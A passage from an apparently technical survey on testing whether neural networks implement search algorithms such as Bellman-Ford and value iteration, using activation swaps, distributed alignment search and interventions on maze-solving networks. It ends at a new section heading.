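Not every algorithm for computing a map repairs it like this. Bellman-Ford finds shortest distances in a graph, and in its usual form a node keeps its current distance unless a neighbour offers a shorter one. On a grid where each move has length 1, the update is

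d′(s) = min( d(s), 1 + min over neighbours t of d(t) )

while the distance to the goal stays at 0. If we remove the first term, d(s), every distance is recomputed from its neighbours. In the corridor, this second rule is value iteration in different units, since a cell d moves from the goal is worth 0.9^(d−1). Here the end wall makes cell 1 a neighbour of itself.

Both rules start with an infinite distance everywhere except at the goal, and on an ordinary run they produce the same map at every update. In the base run, the correct distances for cells 1 to 4 are 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the source run, cell 2 is next to the goal, so its distance is 1. If we copy that entry into the base map, the two rules then produce different maps.

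| Updates after the swap | Recomputing every entry | Keeping the smaller entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 1, 2, 1 | 4, 1, 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |

The recomputed map recovers after three updates, even without discounting, because each additional move adds 1 to the false distance. The Bellman-Ford map never recovers, because taking a minimum cannot raise an entry. Cell 2 becomes a permanent false goal, with a lower number than the cells on either side. If we copied all four source distances, the map would settle at 0, 1, 2, 1, and an agent in cell 2 would move away from the real goal however long the algorithm ran.

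An entry that is too high has the opposite effect. The source's distance for cell 4 is 3, but the correct distance is 1. Bellman-Ford corrects it at the next update, and no other cell changes because cell 3 keeps its old distance of 2. Under the recomputing rule, the error travels to cell 1 and disappears after the fourth update. Either of these swaps would distinguish the two rules, which no test on ordinary runs could do.

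The name "Bellman-Ford" can refer to more than one update rule. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph neural network, a model that updates each node using its neighbours. The network was trained to compute two steps of Bellman-Ford. The paper's formula for the update is a minimum over the neighbours alone, which, taken literally, discards a node's old distance unless the node also counts as its own neighbour at distance 0. The network receives each node's old state at every layer, so it could in principle learn to keep or discard the old distance. A search of its 18,240 internal connections recovered the ten-parameter circuit that theory predicted. The search used gradients to estimate how the output would change if activations came from a corrupted version of the graph, rather than swapping one node's distance and following the result.

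Other work on Bellman-Ford comes closer to what such a swap requires. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) defines the update for any non-negative node labels, so the update also applies to value maps that no ordinary run would produce. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that a graph network whose weights meet certain conditions approximates a single step of Bellman-Ford, which is what a swap between steps tests.

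A network with weights set by hand would be a useful check on the method. *Mind The Gap* (2025) describes one, a 500-parameter version of Bellman-Ford. Each node has four numbers: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path and its own identity. The network leaves a node's state unchanged when the node is not eligible for expansion. A researcher could change one distance without first finding where the network stores it.

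Trained networks can also differ in whether they repair stored values. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to combine a sequence of permutations and give the running result at every position. After the computation had passed a position, they replaced the state stored there. One model, trained on permutations of five items, repaired almost all the damage within a loop, while the other three tested kept the damage permanently.

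Zhang and colleagues also copied the states for the start of a sequence from one input's run into another's. The self-repairing model returned to the base input's results 99% of the time, while a model trained on permutations of four items kept 97% to 100% of the source's results. The two models were trained on different tasks, so they don't behave identically, and neither task involves a value map. Still, the results show that training can produce both kinds of storage, so a researcher can't assume that a swapped entry will fade or that it will last.

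### Networks built to hold a value map

The 1998 maze network in *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* produces its map by feeding its output back in as an input 20 times, receiving the maze again each time. Every square uses the same weights, and the design needs only five distinct neurons.

In 2016, Tamar and colleagues built value iteration into the structure of a network. A value iteration network first converts a picture of the maze into a map of rewards. A convolution then combines the rewards with the current values to give each cell one number per action, and the largest of these becomes the cell's new value. The network repeats this step, then chooses a move using the numbers for the agent's current cell. Training sets the rewards and the convolution's weights, so the network can learn value iteration but isn't guaranteed to.

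This design makes the mapping easy to propose because the layer that should hold the value map is known in advance, but the predictions would still depend on the details of the network. The convolution covers a 3×3 block, so a change could also spread diagonally. It uses the same weights at every cell, including obstacles. Tamar and colleagues suggest that the network can avoid obstacles by giving them negative rewards, in which case a high enough false value could spread through a wall. The number of updates grows with the size of the grid so that information from the goal can reach every cell, which also gives the network time to erase a swap made at the beginning.

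Tamar and colleagues judged their networks by the moves the networks predicted and the routes they followed on new maps. The closest published swaps were done in other maze solvers, which have no layer designed to hold values.

### Whole-state swaps in maze solvers

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks on 9×9 mazes, giving some the maze only at the start and others the maze again at every iteration. The researchers then ran each network on 13×13 mazes for 50 iterations and replaced all its features with those from 50 iterations on a different maze.

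| Network | Mazes solved without a swap | Mazes solved after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Maze given once | 87% | 0% |
| Maze given once, modified training | 95% | 0% |
| Maze given at every iteration | 100% | 97% |
| Maze given at every iteration, modified training | 100% | 100% |

Bansal and colleagues expected the first two networks to solve the source maze, since the base maze was no longer present anywhere. Solving the source maze counted as a failure, so the zeros don't mean that these networks broke down. The other two networks recovered in an average of 34 and 29 iterations.

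A network running value iteration would recover like this, but one running Bellman-Ford would not if its features contained the distances, because distances that were too short would stay that way. The recovery is still poor evidence for a value map, because any process that receives the maze again and settles on the same answer from every starting point would also recover. The experiment checked only whether the network found the right route, so it doesn't show whether cells near the goal recovered before distant ones, as they would under value iteration.

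Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, turned the same kind of swap into a general score. They let a network settle on two inputs, exchanged the settled states, let it settle again, and measured how closely each new state's direction matched that of the one first reached on the same input. On 13×13 mazes, one network scored 1.00 and solved every maze, while another scored 0.32 and solved 87%. When they started the networks from the most disruptive states they could find, the first still solved every maze and the second solved none. A high score rules out a map that keeps its errors permanently, but it leaves open the same alternatives to value iteration as Bansal and colleagues' result.

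Zhou and colleagues tested a released version of the Bansal network by freezing each pixel's activations at the iteration when its answer stopped changing. The network then solved none of 32 mazes. When they waited four more iterations before freezing each pixel, it solved all 32. Freezing a settled value would do no harm in value iteration, but a pixel's answer here is only whether it belongs to the route, which can become final before its value does. A researcher who swaps activations as soon as the route appears may therefore be copying a map that has not settled.

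In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a newer maze solver, the effect of a swap depends on which state is swapped and when. The model has a high-level state that updates slowly and a low-level state that updates more often. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) replaced one of these states with the corresponding state from a different 30×30 maze, using 250 pairs of mazes. Without a swap, 92% of the model's routes were valid. Swapping the high-level state had little effect before the last of 16 steps, but swapping it at the last step lowered the share of valid routes by 26 percentage points. We would expect this pattern if the model recomputes that state at each step.

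The results for the low-level state are harder to reconcile with value iteration. From the fifth step onwards, swapping it reduced performance by 43 to 56 points, even when many steps remained. Setting it to zero at a single step never reduced performance by more than 4.5 points. Value iteration should repair both kinds of error, given enough updates. The model seems able to rebuild a missing low-level state but not to discard one from another maze. Rodrigues and Kang measured whether the altered routes were valid, not whether they matched a particular algorithm's prediction, so the result doesn't identify what the low-level state contains.

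Changing a single cell gives a rough check on how far changes spread. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to the activations of one maze cell and measured how much of the resulting change stayed within one step along the route. In the high-level state, the share was 37% for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and 58% for the related Tiny Recursive Model, compared with about 3% by chance. One update of value iteration would keep all of the change within one step. But these models use attention, which can connect distant cells directly, and a single pass through their layers could perform several updates. Also, because the researchers added noise instead of a value from another run, value iteration gives no specific new map to compare with the result.

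## Finding which activations hold which cell

Before copying the entry for cell (4,4) from one run into another, a researcher has to state which activations hold it. In the algorithm the entry is one item in a list, but a network may spread it over many units, which may also hold other information. The mapping from cells to activations can be anything from a fixed rule with no fitted parameters to a second, trained neural network. A more flexible mapping is more likely to pass a swap test, but passing is then weaker evidence about the network.

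### From fixed positions to learned rotations

In a convolutional maze network, each layer is a grid of the same shape as the maze, and each position has a vector of activations with one number per channel. The simplest mapping pairs cell (4,4) with the vector at position (4,4). Researchers don't have to fit this mapping, so they can't tailor it to the test. But the vector may also hold whether the cell is a wall, whether the search has visited it and what its neighbours contain, and copying the vector replaces all of this at once. Occasionally a single channel has a clear meaning, as in one Sokoban agent, but usually researchers have to find the relevant part of the vector.

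A linear probe is one way to find it. The probe gives each channel a weight, uses the same weights at every position, and predicts from the weighted sum whether the cell is in the frontier. If w is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, the researcher can copy only the part of the vector that lies along w:

h′ = h_base + (w · (h_source − h_base)) w

Researchers have read plans from Sokoban agents with probes of this kind. But the network may not use the direction that a probe finds.

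Distributed alignment search, or DAS, fits the direction to the effect of the swap instead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it with a two-unit network that computes "p and q". With true as 1 and false as 0, the units are p and q rotated by 20°:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

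The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Take (false, true) as the base input and (true, true) as the source. Copying p from the source should change the output to "true". If we copy h₁, it rises from −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is only 1.54 and the output stays "false". If we first rotate the two units back by 20°, p and q become separate coordinates. Copying p and then rotating forward again gives units of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true".

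In a trained network nobody knows the angle, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
3. Rotate both with the same matrix R, and replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source.
4. Rotate back and let the base run continue.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust R by gradient descent to make that answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

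If D is a matrix that keeps the variable's coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new activations and the quantity to minimise are

ĥ = R⁻¹ [ (I − D) R h_b + D R h_s ]

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(algorithm's answer | base input, ĥ)

where N is the number of training pairs. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks. But in one of them, the subspace (the group of rotated coordinates) that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", actually held the identities of the two words. Similarly, a subspace that seems to hold whether (4,4) is in the frontier might instead hold both the step at which the search found (4,4) and the current step.

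The method is also harder to apply to an array of 100 cells. It requires each cell to have its own coordinates, at right angles to those of every other cell, so a layer with 64 activations has too few dimensions for all 100. And about 10³⁰ subsets of cells could be swapped together, so training and testing can only use a sample of them.

### One mapping for all cells

Suppose a convolutional layer has 32 channels on a 10×10 grid, or 3,200 activations. How much has to be fitted depends heavily on whether the cells share a mapping.

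| Mapping | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Whole channel vector at the matching position | 0 |
| One direction, shared by all positions | 32 |
| A separate direction at each position | 3,200 |
| A separate direction for each cell, through the whole layer | 320,000 |
| A rotation of the whole layer | 5,118,400 |

If each cell has its own direction, a successful swap at (2,3) is no evidence that a swap at (4,4) will work, and a researcher could find 100 directions that work for 100 unrelated reasons. A researcher can instead fit one shared direction on 60 cells and test whether it works on the other 40. One would expect a convolutional network to have a shared direction, because it applies the same weights at every position. The test should use new mazes as well as new cells, because the cells of one maze are far from independent.

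Failure on the held-out cells would be harder to interpret. The network may treat the edges of the grid differently, and the architecture of a transformer that reads the maze as text doesn't require it to store every cell in the same way. A separate mapping for each cell could still be correct in these cases, but it would need more evidence.

Sharing also helps with the problem that successful mappings are rarely unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two algorithms against every possible group of units and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

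Something similar can happen on a grid. Suppose every start and goal lies on the diagonal from (1,1) to (5,5) and there are no walls. A mapping that pairs each cell with the activations for its mirror image, such as (2,4) with those for (4,2), would then predict every path length correctly. Testing a goal away from the diagonal would expose the error. Requiring the mapping to use the same direction for every cell, at the position matching that cell, would also rule it out, because the mirrored mapping uses the wrong positions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not establish where the network represents each variable. Establishing this also requires committing to a separate group of activations for each variable.

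### When any algorithm fits any network

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the mapping to be linear. The rotation R could be any function that can be reversed, including a neural network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without some restriction the test becomes empty: any algorithm can be mapped to any network with perfect agreement on every interchange intervention. The theorem has five assumptions:

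- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table because each input produces a unique pattern of activations. After a swap, the mixture of base and source coordinates is usually one that no single input produces, so the map can convert it into whatever activations give the required answer.

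The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In the first task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. A small trained network did this with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables were no longer present in usable form. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

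The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, had learned the task. Non-linear maps fitted the algorithm to all of these models, and perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted the algorithm to it nearly perfectly throughout training.

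Not every flexible map succeeds in practice. On the first task, the same type of map stayed near 50% for an algorithm that first copies one of the objects, apparently because the map was too small. But a map's success can't by itself establish that a network runs an algorithm. The paper concludes that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks encode information. It recommends linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, but it offers no principled rule for making that trade-off.

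In a maze task, the activations of a whole layer normally reveal where the walls and the start are, so a large enough map could compute the frontier itself. The researcher would then be testing the map's search instead of the network's. A map that receives only the channel vector at one position has much less information with which to do this. Restricting the positions available to a map may therefore matter as much as making it linear.

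### Restrictions and controls

The usual argument for linear maps is practical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes linear decodability as a reasonable heuristic for what later parts of a system can easily use. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task. But requiring linearity can exclude the right map, as in the smaller recurrent networks studied by Csordás and colleagues, which stored their sequences in a form that separate linear subspaces for each position could not capture.

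Testing on new inputs is a second safeguard. The non-linear map for the sentence task had low accuracy on names missing from its training data. The same test on a grid holds out some cells from training, and a lookup table should also have low accuracy on those cells.

Testing on held-out inputs rules out effects that are specific to the training examples, but not a shift that works equally well for all of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS often changes a language model's output more than copying the entire state at the same place does. On one benchmark, this excess persisted on held-out prompts in 223 of 224 cases.

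An untrained network is also a useful control. If a mapping scores as well on random weights as on trained ones, the score isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Even an untrained convolutional network carries information about a wall to the matching position, so a mapping for walls could score well without any training. But this control applies to the network as a whole, so it can't show whether the trained network uses the particular activations assigned to (4,4).

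For that, Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend copying the whole state at the same place, which requires no fitting. In six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state copy at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Copying part of the state can have a larger effect than copying all of it if copying the rest would push the output back. Suppose the change from base to source is (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying everything raises the output by 1. Copying along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it favours such directions. Most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect of the whole-state copy.

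In a maze network, the reference would be the effect of copying the whole channel vector at (4,4). The base and source mazes should have the same walls, or the copy will transfer information about walls along with the search state. If copying along one fitted direction then has a much larger effect than copying the entire vector, the extra effect comes from the fitting and should not count as evidence that the direction isolates the frontier entry.

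### Directions that work for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows how even a single linear direction can be misleading. Its example is a network that has three hidden units and returns its input, x. The first unit equals x but has no connection to the output, the second is always 0, and the third equals x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third.

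With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Copying along the direction that weights the first two units equally also gives 5, because it changes the base state to (3, 2, 1) and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Yet neither of the first two units contributes to the output in a normal run. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second, which can affect it, is always 0.

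Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the output stays at 1, exposing the illusion. Another check compares how much the inputs vary along the two parts. In a language model, one illusory direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the whole layer's output increased it by 8%.

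Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that an intervention is not wrong merely because it uses activations that later layers ignore, since a network can store a variable partly along directions that those layers don't read. This is a fair objection to treating every ignored component as a fault, but the checks are still needed.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a broader version of the problem in which both directions can be active in normal runs. A mapping can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to add two-digit numbers and looked for the carried 1. The sum of 27 and 64 is 91, and swapping in "no carry" from another sum should give 81. Rotations could not find this variable, but a slightly freer linear map could. Yet deleting the two coordinates involved only lowered accuracy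 on ordinary sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. The same approach could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which a true carry would not allow. Deletion is not conclusive, since models can compensate for missing parts, but the two results together make a strong case against the mapping.

With an array of 100 cells, a mapping has many chances to pass the test by accident. If the output is just a move, the mapping can pass by connecting some trace of (4,4) to an activation direction that makes the agent turn left. The best protection is to swap the same entry in mazes where the algorithm would produce different results. Adding (4,4) to the frontier might shorten the route in one maze, do nothing in another and lead around a wall in a third. An activation direction that always pushes the agent towards the same output would not reproduce all three results.

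### Activations outside their normal range

Swapping activations can create states that the network never produces by itself, even when the mapping is correct. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They show that exhaustive swapping will eventually leave the normal range for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. In such a box, each coordinate can take any of its values regardless of the others. The cells of a frontier constrain one another, so a single-cell swap that creates an inconsistent state will leave the normal range even if the mapping is perfect.

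Moving a state outside the range that normal inputs produce is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but it matters when it activates something new. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class B state changed the answer to A, as intended. In one of the two cases, this happened only because the change switched on a unit that is silent for every normal input. Moving the altered state back into the range of normal class A states removed the effect. A test that checked only the answers would have counted the original intervention as a success. They also built a case in which an altered state gave the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated one in others.

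Evidence from trained models suggests that an altered context can change conclusions. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies circuits, subsets of a network's connections thought to carry out a task. A standard score is computed after replacing the signals outside the circuit. In 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new inputs. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. The study compares circuits rather than mappings for single variables, but replacing signals creates the same kind of difficulty for both.

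Grant and colleagues propose adding a second term to the DAS objective. For each swap, they average natural states in which the algorithm's variables have the values the swap should produce, and penalise the altered state's distance from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to normal ones without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with two variables, a version that handles each variable separately cut the measured difference from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. It also transferred better to classes left out of training. They caution that the method lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

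For 100 cells, only treating each entry separately looks practical. Few mazes will share an entire frontier, but many will have (4,4) in it, and averaging their activations gives a value for that entry. If no search produces the combined state, keeping each entry normal can't make the combination normal.

### Locating many variables together

DAS has to search every candidate layer for every variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many of both. *PLOT* matches all the variables to candidate locations at once. For each variable, it records how the algorithm's output changes when the variable's value is swapped between pairs of inputs. For each group of activations, it records how the network's output changes when those activations are swapped between the same pairs. It then pairs variables with locations that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a method for matching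 two collections with the smallest total mismatch. This matching step needs no gradient descent.

The test closest to a search array used 4-bit addition. A recurrent network read the bits from right to left and updated a state of 16 activations at each step. The algorithm has three internal carries, each computed from the one before, much as each frontier depends on the last. In the run the paper describes in detail, the method matched the three carries to the states after the first, second and third steps, as expected. Its swaps were right 93.6% of the time on average over five runs. When the method chose the step and DAS found the direction, accuracy rose to 99.1%, the same as a full DAS search, and the search took 15 seconds instead of 55. On multiple-choice questions with the language model Gemma-2-2B, the combination was about 20 times faster than full DAS, but its average accuracy was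 87.5%, compared with 89.6% for full DAS.

There are only three carries, compared with 100 cells, and the carries affect different digits of the answer. Many frontier cells have the same effect on a path length, so the method could not distinguish them using that output alone. With a maze network that marks the whole route, the method can compare 100 outputs instead of one, and varying the walls and goals would separate more of the cells. It still could not identify cells that never affect the route, because they would have no effects to match.

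## Maze-solving networks: swapping a goal map and changing one cell

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) swapped part of a network's state between mazes to find out how the network represents its goal. The network controls an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, and Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning on 100,000 mazes. At every time step, it receives a picture of the maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put.

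During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes goes to the top right corner. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was less likely to do so when the cheese was many steps away, and probably also when it was far away in a straight line. Straight-line distance would not affect a network that only searched for the shortest route.

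A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. Together these 11 channels form a goal map, an array that marks the location of the goal.

### Copying the goal map from another maze

If the 11 channels hold only the location of the cheese, copying them from another maze should make the agent behave as if the cheese were where it is in that maze, and should change nothing if the cheese is in the same place in both. Mini and colleagues tried both kinds of swap in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11% when it was in the same place.

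The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something else, perhaps information about the source maze's walls. The 40% is harder to interpret because it counts any change of action, whether or not the new action leads towards the copied location. Also, the action should often stay the same, since the old and new locations may be in the same direction from the decision square. The figure is therefore not an interchange intervention accuracy, which would compare each altered action with the predicted one.

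Mini and colleagues got a weaker result from another measurement. In 30 mazes, they calculated how much the action probabilities changed on average across all open squares, and repeated this with 11 other randomly chosen channels.

| Channels copied | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 channels that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

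Copying the goal map from a maze with the cheese in the same place still caused 70% as much change as copying it from a random maze. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this reduction is smaller than they would expect if the channels held only the cheese's location. They add that they may have chosen channels with a large effect on the actions, and that an average can't show whether the changes are concentrated at a few important squares.

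The result also depended on where the source maze's cheese was. The agent usually headed for the copied location when it was near the top right corner. When the copied location was at the bottom right, the agent mostly went to the top right anyway. The swap may still have worked in those cases, because the unaltered agent also ignores real cheese in some places. The fairest comparison is with the agent's behaviour when the cheese really is at the copied location.

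### Redirecting the agent with one activation

Mini and colleagues made that comparison for a different intervention. They chose a target square and set the corresponding activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to 5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The agent often walked to the target region, even when there was cheese elsewhere in the maze. The edit can't target an exact square because the channel's 16×16 grid covers a game grid of 25×25 squares.

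To measure success, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for every possible target. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to each square. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n moves along that route, then

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and setting one activation to 1.0 in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. If every move towards a target ten steps away had a probability of 0.695, the agent would have only a 2.6% chance of reaching it without a pause or a wrong turn. Placing real cheese on the target produced higher scores than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in some other way.

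Scores were lower for targets farther from the path between the bottom left and top right corners. The unaltered agent is also less likely to go to those squares. Mini and colleagues divided the score with the edit by the score without it and got a ratio above 1 at every distance from that path. The edit therefore helped even in remote parts of the maze, but there it often wasn't enough to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the top right.

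They also tried to make the agent ignore the cheese. With the agent at the start, they recorded the whole layer once with the cheese in the maze and once without it. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the layer's activations as the agent moved. At the start square, this leaves exactly the activations of the maze without cheese:

with cheese − (with cheese − without cheese) = without cheese

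When the agent is at the start, the subtraction is therefore an interchange intervention on the whole layer. The agent is then certain to act as if there were no cheese, whatever the layer represents, so only the results on other squares are informative. In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent much less likely to move towards the cheese from the decision square. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector had no effect, perhaps because the cheese was already there.

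### Why a goal map is not search state

A goal map stays the same throughout a search, while a frontier changes at every step. The goal map also contains no information about the walls, unlike a map of distances. In the 3×3 grid with a wall in the middle, moving the goal from h to f changes two entries of the goal map but changes the distance to the goal for six of the eight open cells.

Breadth-first search, value iteration and dead-end filling all take the goal's location as input, so changing that input would make any of them lead the agent to the new goal. A successful swap of the goal map therefore gives no evidence about which of them the network runs, or whether it runs a search algorithm at all. To find out, one would have to intervene on something the network computes from both the goal and the walls, probably in a later layer. Mini and colleagues intervened only on the layer with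 the 11 channels.

A follow-up, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, studies an agent with several items to collect. The agent's network marks regions of interest with strongly negative activations, which become much more positive as the agent collects the items. These activations appear to track which targets remain rather than which cells a search has reached.

### Adding and removing connections in maze transformers

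A search also needs the layout of the maze. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, edited individual parts of the layout inside two transformers, Stan and Terry. Each model receives a maze as text that lists every pair of connected cells in random order, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the goal. The model then writes out the route one cell at a time. The mazes have no loops, so each has only one correct route. Stan solved 96.6% of them and Terry 94.3%.

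An earlier paper, *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that such models represent the layout linearly, but Spies and colleagues report that interventions based on probes had been difficult. They instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Terry represents each connection with a single feature, which is active at the semicolon after that pair of cells. Stan combines a feature specific to each connection with a general one shared by all connections. A probe gives only one direction for each connection, so an edit along it would also disturb Stan's general feature. Spies and colleagues think this is why the earlier interventions failed.

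To find out where the features come from, they took the first layer's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and replaced their outputs with averages from mazes that lacked a given connection. The features for that connection changed mainly when the replaced heads were ones that attend from a semicolon back to the two cells before it. The pattern was clear in Stan and less so in Terry.

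For the main experiment, the researchers switched each connection's feature on or off in 200 examples. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample of mazes. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection missing from the text has no semicolon of its own. To remove a connection, they set its feature to zero. They counted an edit as successful if the model's route was correct for the altered maze.

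Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did. But the failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's features. To test a removal, Spies and colleagues had to give Stan a maze with an additional connection, and Stan can't solve mazes with more connections than its training mazes had, even without an edit. It could still use an additional connection when they added it directly to the activations.

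In Terry, which can handle longer inputs, removing connections was still less effective than adding them. Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers may rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Another possible explanation is that switching off the feature leaves the names of the two cells in the text, so later layers could still recover the connection. When a connection is added, nothing in the text explicitly contradicts it.

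These edits change the layout that a search works on. In the update F′ = N(F) \ V, the connections determine which cells count as neighbours, N(F), but they are not part of the frontier or the visited set. However, adding a connection between two cells that already have a path between them creates a loop, and dead-end filling would leave the whole loop in its answer. If the model takes the new shortcut, that is evidence against dead-end filling, but the model could still be using breadth-first search, value iteration or something else.

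### What a visible wavefront shows

Recurrent maze solvers are a more natural place to look for a frontier, because some visibly spread information across the maze. But apparently no one has published an experiment that copies a frontier, a visited set or a distance map between two runs of a trained recurrent maze solver and compares the result with an algorithm's prediction. The closest experiments, such as those by Bansal and colleagues and by Rodrigues and Kang, swap the whole state.

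In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) trained a recurrent convolutional network to choose an agent's next move in mazes of up to 15×15 cells, and it chose correctly in every test maze of 129×129 cells. To see how information spreads, they compared the network's state at each iteration with its final state. More positions reached their final state as the iterations continued, forming a clear wavefront. In one example, the network was uncertain about the next move until iteration 10, when the positions near the agent settled and the network chose "down".

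The edge of the settled area looks like the frontier of a search from the goal, but the effect of the goal has to spread gradually through a convolutional network whatever the network computes. Breadth-first search, Bellman-Ford and value iteration could all produce this pattern, because all three can settle the cells in order of their distance from the goal. Identifying the settled area also requires the final state, which the network doesn't have while it is still running. A visited set would record which positions have been settled, but a position can stop changing without the network recording it.

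Swapping the state of one cell could narrow down the possibilities. Suppose a corridor has 20 cells, with the goal at cell 20 and the agent at cell 10, and the wave spreads from the goal one cell per iteration. It reaches the agent at iteration 10, and the correct move is to the right. In the source run the goal is at cell 1, so the wave reaches cell 5 at iteration 4. If we copy the state of cell 5 into the base run at iteration 4, the copied state starts a second wave, which reaches the agent from the left at iteration 9.

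In breadth-first search, the agent would then go left, and the real wave could not change this because cell 10 would already be in the visited set. Bellman-Ford would also keep the wrong answer, because the false distance to the left is shorter and never increases. Value iteration would point the agent left at iteration 9 but right from iteration 10 onwards, because it recomputes the false values and they keep shrinking. This swap would therefore distinguish value iteration from the other two algorithms.

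### Models that solve most of the maze at once

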